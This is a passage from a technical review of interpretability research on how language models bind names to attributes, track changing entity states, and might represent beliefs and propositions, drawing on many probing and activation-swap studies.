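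The tag doesn't have to be attached to a person's name either. Feng and Steinhardt also used statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". In some texts, both statements used the name Carol, and only the country distinguished one Carol from the other. Swapping the countries' tags then made the model swap their hobbies almost perfectly.

They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on five-word sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The words were arbitrary and the pairings changed each time. Swapping the tag at the final word made the network give the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases,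 even in a network with no attention. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of only five words, and to 44% when each word appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. At least in such small networks, whether tags emerge seems to depend more on varied training data than on the transformer's design.

### Does the model really match tags?

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads match entities to attributes by comparing their tags, but they did not observe this step. In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues noted that the original method recovers only differences between tags, so it cannot show how an entity's tag relates to its attribute's. They proposed that a matrix H connects the two tags, so that the score b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is high only when k = k′, and used this to build their propositional probes.

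Oh and Demberg used texts about boxes and their contents to test whether an attention head finds an item by comparing the tag in its query with the tags in the keys. If it does, changing either the query's tag or the keys' tags should redirect attention to another item, and changing both should leave attention where it was. In Google's Gemma-2 9B, changing the query redirected the head's strongest attention in 47% of cases, and changing the keys did so in 31%. Changing both redirected it in 12%, compared with 6% for a random direction.

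The pattern differed in two Llama models. Changing the keys redirected attention in 30% and 36% of cases, but changing the query did so in only 1% and 6%, and doing both did not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg caution that their method assumes linear tags and may miss part of the mechanism if the models store tags differently. Still, the evidence that an item has a tag is much stronger than the evidence that every model retrieves it by the simple matching rule.

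### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model does not use binding IDs. It is a multiple-choice question that gives the options before the film review they apply to:

- Original text: "C: Negative", then "A: Positive"
- Counterfactual text: "A: Negative", then "C: Positive"

In a multiple-choice task, the model has to say which letter labels the sentiment that fits a review. The experiment used Tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. The counterfactual text gives the options different letters but keeps their wording and order. The experiment copied activations from this text into the original only at the end of each option's line, covering the last part of "Negative" or "Positive" and the space after it. This almost completely switched the model to the counterfactual letters. The binding ID hypothesis predicts no change, because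 under that hypothesis these activations hold the option and its tag, which are the same in both texts.

The activation at "Negative" must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, in which the model stores one item at the other's token without a tag linking them. This is possible because the letter comes first, so later tokens can copy it. But word order alone doesn't explain why the model binds directly here, since in CAPITALS the name also comes before the country, and the country's activation still worked with a different name.

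### Short texts and one attribute each

As Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs and asked only for the last item of each. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) used a retrieval task modelled on CAPITALS with up to 400 people and cities, and Qwen3-VL models answered about 98% of questions correctly at the maximum length. Such scores do not show that the models keep 400 distinguishable tags, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also retrieve items from long lists in other ways.

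A single number per pair also doesn't identify which relation holds. Propositional probes can work without this information because a country, a food and an occupation are different kinds of word. But if a table was manufactured in Australia and designed in France, both values are countries and both belong to the table. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied such texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* and found that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B represent two numbers for each attribute, one for the entity and one for the relation.

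### An abstract tag or an order label?

In every CAPITALS text, the first name belongs with the first country and the second name with the second, so a label that meant only "first of its kind" or "second of its kind" would pair them correctly. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) observe in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that binding ID and order are interchangeable when each entity has exactly one attribute. They also found a direction in activation space that encodes order and affects binding.

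None of Feng and Steinhardt's main tests distinguishes a binding ID from an order label. They computed Δ_A by subtracting first countries from second countries, so it would include any order label. The position test changes where an activation appears to be, but a label already written into the activation would move with it. Order labels would also transfer between tasks, and PARALLEL lists the countries in the same order as the names. Li and Webb's swap has the same limitation, because they define the two tags by whether a pair comes first or second.

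A text that pairs names and countries out of order would distinguish abstract tags from pure order labels. If Alice and Bob live in the capitals of Thailand and France, but in the reverse order, Alice belongs with France. An abstract tag could mark Alice and France as a pair, whereas pure order labels would match Alice with Thailand because both come first.

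## Order, name and direct pointer: three ways to retrieve a bound item

Dai and colleagues call this kind of order label an ordering ID. It records an item's position (first, second, third and so on) among items of its kind, whether or not the text links the item to anything else. Their 2024 experiments used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H and so on. The model had to complete "Box Z contains the".

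To find the label, they collected the activations at the box's letter in the final phrase of 1,000 such texts. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced the boxes. Models from the Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia families showed the same pattern.

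A box that comes later in the order also sits further into the text, so the direction might have reflected the number of tokens before each box rather than its order. Dai and colleagues tested this by putting filler such as "I see that" before the list, which moves every box further into the text without changing its place in the order. The boxes' values on the direction correlated strongly with their order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

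The direction might also have encoded which thing is in which box. A control test therefore used texts that mention the same things and boxes in the same order but put nothing in a box: the coffee and Box Z are scattered around, the stone is here, Box M is there. The values along the direction for each box and its corresponding thing still correlated almost as strongly as before, so the direction mainly encodes order.

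### Moving a box along the order

The model also uses this direction to answer. In this text the seven things were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. When Dai and colleagues pushed the activation for Box Z one to six steps along the direction, the model's answers for the box's contents were, in turn, stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. They explain the repeated map and missing coat by proposing that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within a range and sometimes jumps over one.

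They studied activations only in the final phrase, so their results don't show how the model assigns order while it reads the list. They varied the pairing by putting the seven things into two, three or five boxes, and a thing and its own box still tended to lie closer together on the direction than other pairs. But the things always came in the same order as their boxes, so these texts lack the reversed pairing needed to distinguish an abstract tag from an order label.

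Two earlier studies looked at circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch a variable's value in short arithmetic problems. Swapping in these components' outputs from a problem with a different value had to change the answer accordingly, while swapping them in from a problem with a different operation had to leave the answer unchanged. Of 1,640 components, nine attention heads and one MLP met both requirements more than 80% of the time. With only the first requirement, the method selected late MLPs instead, which possibly write out the finished answer.

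Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied what information a model uses to retrieve an object. On texts with seven boxes, 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B were enough to match the whole model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object, others pass information to the last token, and others use the position to find the object and copy it. The information passed along is mostly the object's position, not its name or the letter of its box.

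### Three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by position the prevailing view, and found that it breaks down in longer lists. Their texts consist of groups such as "Ann loves ale". The question names one member of a group and asks for another. They distinguish three ways to find the answer:

- The positional mechanism works out which group the question is about, say the second, and returns the item in that place.
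- The lexical mechanism keeps the word in the question, say "Ann", and returns the item bound to that word.
- The reflexive mechanism obtains a pointer to the answer itself, say to "ale", and follows it to the place where "ale" stands in the text.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because the model reads from left to right, even though a model that can point to "ale" has apparently already found the answer. For the question "What does Ann love?", the lexical mechanism works well because "Ann" comes before "ale". The activation at "ale" can therefore store her name, and a later search for "Ann" will find it there.

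"Who loves ale?" is harder, because the answer is at "Ann", an earlier token that cannot receive information from "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model copies a pointer to "Ann" forward to "ale". When the question mentions ale, the model finds "ale" in the list and follows the pointer to "Ann". In the cup text, "Who thinks it is red?" would need this extra step, but "What colour does Ben think it is?" would not.

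They tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the word in the question to the same word in the list and to the token after it, in layers 8 to 12, reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after another member of its group, accuracy was still 90% even when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every item in the list, in every layer. The reflexive mechanism needs this attention because it gets its pointer from the list, whereas the lexical mechanism can use the word in the question directly.

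### One swap, three answers

The pair of texts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use as their example looks like this:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second group | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third group | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth group | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
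| Answer | tea | pie |

They take the residual stream vector at the last token of the counterfactual run, from the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, and put it into the original run. Ann's group is second in the counterfactual text. If the vector carries "second group", the model will look in the second group of the original text and answer "jam". If it carries "Ann", the model will find what Ann loves in the original text and answer "ale". If it carries a direct pointer to "pie", the model will answer "pie", which is in the third group of the original text. If it carries nothing the model uses for retrieval, the answer will remain "tea".

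To tell a pointer to "pie" from the word itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues then replaced "pie" in the counterfactual text with "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original. The swap did not make the model answer "cod" at the same layer, but it did one layer later. The model can therefore give an answer that is absent from the text, but at the earlier layer it had only a pointer to a word the text didn't contain. In such cases it relied on position instead, and often chose an item near the one at that position.

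### The weak middle of a long list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these swaps on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks, such as finding which box holds an object or what music someone played on which instrument. They tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten.

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the model's answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the others. Answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms became rarer with distance from the group that position indicated, as if position gave the model only an approximate location.

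The model compensated with the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, with the lexical mechanism when it came last, and with both when it was in the middle of a group of three.

A list of 20 groups is also a longer text, so length might have caused the weakness. To rule this out, they padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the list of 20. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. They found a reason using probes, which easily separated the first and last groups from the rest. The activations of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. This resembles the confusion that Feng and Steinhardt produced by moving two tags close together.

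These percentages come from swaps designed to make the mechanisms indicate different items. In ordinary text, they all indicate the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged for position and one of the other mechanisms to indicate the same item, the model consistently answered with that item. A model can therefore be highly accurate even when its positional signal is imprecise, as long as the other signals are clear.

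### A formula for the mixture

They also fitted a formula that predicts how likely the model is to choose each group. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms after a swap. Group i gets the score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and 1{…} equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. Position thus adds a hump to the scores, while the other two mechanisms each add a spike at a single group. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ from group to group. The width of the hump depends on its place in a list of n groups:

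σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

If σ is 0.5, the curve at a neighbouring group is only 14% as high as at the centre. If σ is 2, it is 88% as high, so the model will often pick a neighbour. Widening the curve also lowers its peak, because the area under it stays the same. The peak at σ = 2 is only a quarter as high as at σ = 0.5, which gives the spikes more influence. A wider curve can therefore explain both the near misses in the middle of the list and the larger role of the other two mechanisms there.

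Gur-Arieh and colleagues performed 150 swaps for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R and averaged the model's probabilities. With 20 groups, this gives 20³ = 8,000 average distributions, and they used 70% of these to fit the formula. They scored its predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

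| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional one | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, with a hump | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
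| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

They summarise this as 95% agreement for the full formula and 44% for the prevailing view. The 44% understates how well position alone can fit, because that version puts all its probability on one group and so does worse than treating every group alike. When position is modelled as a hump spread over nearby groups, it averages 0.76 by itself. Spreading out the position term therefore accounts for more of the improvement than adding the other two mechanisms, which raises agreement from 0.76 to 0.95. These figures compare average distributions, so they do not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

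### Longer texts

Real texts don't list their facts back to back, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task, the mixture of mechanisms changed little even when the filler made the text ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on the positional mechanism, which also became less precise.

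With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except in the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this pattern may help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook information in the middle of a long text. This is still a conjecture, because they tested this much filler on only one small model and one task.

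### Models that rely less on order

All nine models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes token positions in attention, and apply it uniformly in every layer. Many newer models vary it from layer to layer or leave it out of some layers. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the swaps on 22 models, 13 with uniform RoPE and nine with this mixed design. Of the three mechanisms, the positional one had the largest share in every uniform model, while either the lexical or the reflexive one did in every mixed model.

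| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Uniform | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uniform | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% |
| Command R7B | Mixed | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Mixed | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-2B | Mixed | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% |

In the remaining cases, the swap had no effect or produced some other answer. The two types differ clearly at the extremes, but Llama-3.1-8B and Command R7B are nearly alike. The ordering of the two types also does not hold on every task.

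These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared small models, trained by another team, that differed only in how they handled attention and position. In one model, only the layers whose attention was limited to the nearest 128 tokens received position information. Its ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the standard model. Limiting attention in some layers while keeping position information in all of them did not lower the ratio. A linear probe could read an item's ordering ID with 94.8% accuracy in the standard model and 82.7% in the model with restricted position information. In both models, it could identify which object the item belonged to about 99% of the time.

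Retrieving items by content rather than order seems to work well for gathering everything relevant but less well for telling similar labels apart. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each under a key of four hyphenated words, and asked for one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model found the number 97.0% of the time and the model with restricted position information 88.2%. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. But when asked for several numbers stored under one key, the standard model scored 35.0 and the model with restricted position information 80.8.

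### What remains of the single tag

When a text contains only two pairs, each pair is either first or last, where retrieval by position works best. Feng and Steinhardt's short texts were therefore unlikely to reveal that position is less precise for pairs in the middle, or that the other two mechanisms exist.

A single abstract tag is not enough to explain the results in longer lists. The lexical mechanism requires the activation at "ale" to carry something specific to Ann, which is closer to direct binding than to a binding ID. This also limits factorizability. In a two-pair text, a country's activation still worked when it was transplanted to pair with a new person's name. In the middle of a 20-pair list, where position is a weak cue, the transplanted activation might well still carry the name it was originally paired with and fail to match the new one.

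One attention head could combine several of these signals. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares keys that match a query in one feature with keys that don't, holding everything else the same. The difference isolates the subspace in which the head compares that feature. The researchers found small subspaces for binding in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and they can calculate how much each feature adds to an attention score.

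A model's record of order is more than a count of mentions. Dai and colleagues (2026) used texts that give each entity several attributes, and tested the two numbers that mark an attribute's entity and its relation. When they shifted the relation number in the question, the model favoured the attribute for the next relation, as they had predicted. They also shuffled the attributes of later entities. Suppose the text gives the first person's birthplace and then his home, but gives the second person's home before her birthplace. A label based only on order of mention would mark her home as first. The relation numbers instead largely followed the order in which the text had introduced the relations, so her home still counted as second. Relations with similar meanings also received similar numbers, which would be unexpected if the numbers were arbitrary tags or recorded only order.

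## Entity tracking: what happens to a binding when the facts change

Suppose a text says that the apple is in Box 1, and then "Move it to Box 2". To say where the apple is now, a model has to handle the state update, the change that an event makes to an entity's current attributes. It could do so in three ways:

- Overwrite the old binding, so that only the pairing of the apple with Box 2 remains.
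- Add a new binding, keep the old one, and prefer the latest when a question comes.
- Keep the original binding and the instruction to move the apple, and work out where it is only when asked.

In a left-to-right transformer, later words cannot change the activation at the first "apple". The model could only overwrite the binding by writing a new record at a later token, perhaps the full stop after the move, and no longer using the old one.

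### From beakers to boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for updated states in BART and T5. Both models' encoders read in both directions, so the activations at the opening words can reflect later events. The texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix. A linear probe on the activations at a beaker's opening description decoded the final contents of about 75% of beakers. But Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that 87.6% of the beakers had kept their contents or ended up empty. The probe correctly decoded 86.8% of these and only 3.1% of the rest.

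Kim and Schuster designed a behavioural test with seven boxes and up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. GPT-3 mostly repeated a box's initial contents. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on code as well as text, still gave the exact contents more than 25% of the time after seven changes to a box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared pairs of models with and without extra code training and confirmed that code helps. The best model gave the correct contents for 64.9% of boxes that had changed at least once.

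The artificial format probably made the task harder than ordinary reading. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models and people on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People had 40 seconds to read each story and averaged 75% to 79% accuracy. A model with 410 million parameters matched human accuracy when scored by the probabilities it gave to the possible locations, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect.

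### Looking for a running record

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examines how models do this internally, using texts in the style of Kim and Schuster's. In these texts, the Put operation adds an object to a box, Remove takes one out, and Move transfers one to another box. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most experiments used CodeLlama-13B, with checks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

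If the model updates a full record as it reads, the last token might hold the location of every object, whichever box the question is about. The researchers trained one set of linear probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether it was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was less than 30% accurate in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second set was nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

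Probing found little evidence that the model spreads the record over the text, storing each box's contents at its latest mention. Probes on the box number in each operation recovered only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were really there. At the end of the question, these figures rose to 63% and 57%.

The model seems to combine the relevant operations in parallel, since the box's earlier states were most readable at around the same layers as its final state. If the model instead replayed the operations one at a time, in successive layers, after identifying which box matters, the earlier states would be readable in earlier layers than the final state.

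These results have two weaknesses. Linear probes can miss a record stored in another form, and CodeLlama-13B is poor at the task. Without examples in the prompt, it listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 28.5% of the time, so the lack of a running record might only explain why it fails. However, Llama-3.1-70B does better, at 26% to 56% even with empty boxes included, and its probes showed the same pattern. The comparison across layers also used only texts that the models answered correctly.

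*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that transformers trained or fine-tuned on rearrangements of a fixed set of objects learn to combine the rearrangements into a final result across layers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that ordinary models don't need to do this, because the box texts name each object that is moved. Even a model trained on a task that requires updating may not keep a full record of the state. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a transformer learned to follow chains of variable assignments, but probes at the ends of lines recovered the complete program state only 8.9% of the time.

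### Putting in and taking out

The model handles a Put operation much as it handles the opening description. The attention heads that bind an added object to its box are mostly different from those that bind an original object, but either set could largely replace the other. The model also uses the same subspace to carry both objects' positions in the order. Put therefore seems to add a binding of the usual kind without changing the existing ones. The model has difficulty retrieving all the objects in a box. After one Put, CodeLlama-13B often named the original object or the added one, but rarely both.

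Once an object is removed from a box, the model has to stop naming it. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes detected a "remove tag" at both the word "jar" and the box number. Deleting this information at the box number didn't change the answers, but deleting it at "jar" in early layers made the model name the jar again. The tag that affects the answer therefore seems to mark the jar as gone altogether, not just gone from Box 2.

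In the original texts, each object is in only one box, so this shortcut never causes an error. The researchers wrote three new kinds of text in which the shortcut should cause errors, with 300 texts of each kind. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Text and question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
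| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat is weaker evidence than the two pills, because a reader might take "Box 0" for a slip and remove the hat from Box 3, while the pills are unambiguous. Deleting the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with the hat and the pills, but in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, where the model also has to get the two operations in the right order. The researchers could not find the full circuit behind Remove, so it remains unknown how the tag lowers an object's probability at the end of the text.

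### A swap that takes effect at the question

Oh and Demberg study swaps, which move objects without naming them. In their example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. An instruction then swaps the items of Box S and Box R, and the question is what Box R contains. A model that performs a "global state update" would rebind both boxes straight after the swap and later read off "sock". Under the alternative, "retrieval conditioned rebinding", it keeps the original bindings and redirects its search when the question comes. If the swap exchanges the contents of the boxes in pairs i and j, a question about the box in pair k sends the model to pair ρ(k):

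ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other pair

If the pairs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, a question about Box R starts from pair 0. Since ρ(0) = 1, the model fetches the object in pair 1, the sock.

Oh and Demberg tested this with interchange interventions on four Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma-2 9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, in later layers, while information about the two boxes went through the swap sentence. If the model had rebuilt the scene after the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through an updated representation of Box R.

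They also replaced the activation at the full stop after the swap with one from a text that had a different arrangement. This shifted the answer about the box in question but did not transfer that text's arrangement for all three boxes. The same replacement at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box, as expected at the last token. The narrow effect at the full stop is better evidence that the model had not yet stored a complete new scene. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra, distracting swap.

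A circuit of 38 of Gemma-2 9B's 672 attention heads answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size. One group of heads in this circuit selects where to attend. Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a text in which the answer was in the first pair. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the pattern came from a text that had "egg" in place of "sock", the score for "egg" rose by only 0.26. The pattern therefore carried a location, perhaps an ordering ID, rather than the object itself. The same group played this role in two of the other models but not clearly in Llama-3.2 3B, the weakest at the task.

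Oh and Demberg note that their findings agree with those on Put and Remove. In both studies, the models keep the original bindings and work out the current state mainly at the question. In both, the models also store some information about an event before the question, either a tag on the removed object or, in Oh and Demberg's study, which boxes to exchange. The swap instruction doesn't name the objects, yet the models didn't update the bindings, so explicit naming is unlikely to be the whole reason models keep no running record.

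Neither study settles how models handle a chain of swaps. If Box R swaps with Box S, and Box S then swaps with Box T, a model would have to apply the redirections in the right order to locate the rabbit. Oh and Demberg's main experiments involve only one redirection.

### Old values that still compete

A model that keeps its original bindings has to avoid using them once they are out of date. *Lost with a Map* (2026) confirms that, in conversations, models go back to the words that introduced a value. Blocking later tokens from attending to those words reduced accuracy in eight models from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking attention to other stretches of text of the same length made almost no difference.

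In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use "stale binding" to mean answering with an old value of the right variable. They gave Qwen2.5-7B texts that repeatedly reassigned a variable, and 331 of its 333 errors were stale bindings. In a separate test on dialogues about changing preferences, the model still encoded the current value when it answered with an old one. In those cases, a linear probe on its final layer gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. But the model's attention favoured old values more in failures than in correct answers.

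Guo and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value gets 2.7 times the weight of each old one, three old values together still outweigh it. To check that attention matters in real models, they shifted it towards the current value in selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and every answer that had been right stayed right. This shows that the model could use the current value once a separate program had identified it, but not that the model could have found it unaided.

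Models do not simply prefer the latest value. In tests by Guo and colleagues, wrong answers tended to be recently replaced values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) used a different procedure and found that the earliest values appeared as wrong answers instead. In all 39 models in that study, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse.

Much stronger models also make many errors on long chains of changes. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right and Opus 4.8 got 18 right, although nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt included the final state.

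### When the world changes and a belief does not

If Carla paints the green cup yellow after Anna has seen it and left the room, Anna will still think it is green. A model that simply overwrote old values would get Anna's belief wrong.

None of these studies tested beliefs, so applying their findings to Anna is an inference. A model that works out the state when asked could answer both questions, because "green" is still available and the model can use the question to determine whether to include the repainting. In Oh and Demberg's terms, the model would apply the redirection for a question about the cup and skip it for a question about Anna, where the old value is correct even though it counts as an error in stale binding. A model that adds a new binding could also succeed, but it would have to select the latest colour that Anna saw, which requires some record of who saw what.

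The remove tag looks less suitable. In the Sally–Anne story, Anne takes the marble out of the basket while Sally is away. If her action puts a remove tag on "marble" that applies everywhere, the model becomes less likely to answer "a marble" when asked what Sally thinks is in the basket. Researchers could test this by deleting the tag and checking whether answers about Sally's belief improve.

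## From attributes to claims: what using the same machinery would mean

The experiments so far test bindings between a person or thing and something a word or two can name, such as a country or an object in a box. "Anna thinks the cup is blue" binds Anna to a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and doubt, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The proposition here is that the cup is blue, which can be true or false and which several people can believe or doubt. An attitude report is a sentence about someone's relation to a proposition, usually with a verb such as "believes", "hopes" or "knows".

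Written out, an attribute and an attitude report look like this:

WorksAs(Anna, nurse)

Thinks(Anna, Colour(cup, blue))

The second place in Thinks itself contains a binding. If the text has only one cup, a model only needs to link "Anna" to "blue". But if Anna also thinks the plate is white, the model has to bind each colour to an object as well as to Anna.

The two sentences also commit their writer to different claims. "Anna is a nurse" commits the writer to Anna being a nurse, but "Anna thinks the cup is blue" commits the writer only to Anna having that belief. This depends on the verb, since "Anna knows the cup is blue" does commit the writer to the cup being blue.

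### Hard cases

Suppose Anna and Dana both think the cup is blue. They share a belief as two people might share the attribute of being a nurse, but their beliefs concern the same cup, so repainting it red would make both of them wrong. The text may also name the colour only once, as in "Anna and Dana think the cup is blue", and then the activation at "blue" has to match two holders.

Anna can also change her mind while the cup stays the same. If she first thinks it is blue and later thinks it is green, "blue" correctly describes her earlier view but not her present one. The model then needs entity tracking for her belief as well as for the cup.

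To represent a belief about a belief, a model must encode whose belief contains whose, as well as who the holders are. "Ben thinks Anna thinks the cup is blue" and "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" attach the same two people to the same claim. If the activation at "blue" carried only a tag for Anna and a tag for Ben, it would be the same for both sentences.

The last case comes from W. V. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously several times, and believes the man is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he vaguely knows as a pillar of the community. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph does not know this. If the man in the brown hat is tall, so is the man at the beach. But Ralph can believe that the man in the brown hat is a spy without believing that the man at the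 beach is one. Quine called "believes that" referentially opaque, because replacing one description with another of the same person can turn a true report into a false one.

Quine also described a second kind of belief, a relation between Ralph, Ortcutt and the attribute of being a spy, which holds however we describe Ortcutt. In this sense, Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, without contradicting himself. Philosophers disagree about whether there are two relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, some later accounts explain both readings with a single sense of "believe". Either way, a tag that only linked Ralph, Ortcutt and "spy" would not be enough to predict what Ralph will say when he sees Ortcutt at the beach.

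The same problem arises in databases that record who holds each claim. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) discusses Lois Lane, who thinks that Superman can fly but does not know that he is Clark Kent. A program that treats the two names as interchangeable will wrongly derive that she thinks Clark Kent can fly.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, looked for opacity inside GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. They made pairs of sentences that differed only in how they referred to something, and trained a probe to tell whether each pair was equivalent. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.

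The probe made no errors on such simple sentences, but it only had to recognise the verb. When every sentence joined an attitude clause to an ordinary one, accuracy fell to about 50% for both models, which is no better than guessing. Both models are old and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current ones. But the result shows that a probe can seem to detect belief when it has only detected a word like "thinks".

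### How propositional probes work

The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues, presented at ICLR in 2025, come closest to reading claims out of a model. Each text describes two people by country, occupation and favourite food, six propositions in all. The researchers trained the probes on templates such as "Greg lives in Peru". For the harder tests, they used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the filled-in templates as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish.

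The word probes run at layer 20 of 40. The method assigns each attribute they detect to the name with the highest binding similarity, a score for how closely two tokens match in the binding subspace. It then chooses the relation based on the kind of word, using WorksAs for an occupation, LivesIn for a country and LikesToEat for a food.

To find the binding subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding in texts with two people. They moved the two names' tags to their midpoint and did the same with the countries' tags, which left the model unable to tell who lived where. They then considered pushing the names apart along a direction x and the countries apart along a direction y. Neither push helps alone, since the model needs a difference between the names that it can match to a difference between the countries. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right country after both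 pushes. The matrix of second derivatives

H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

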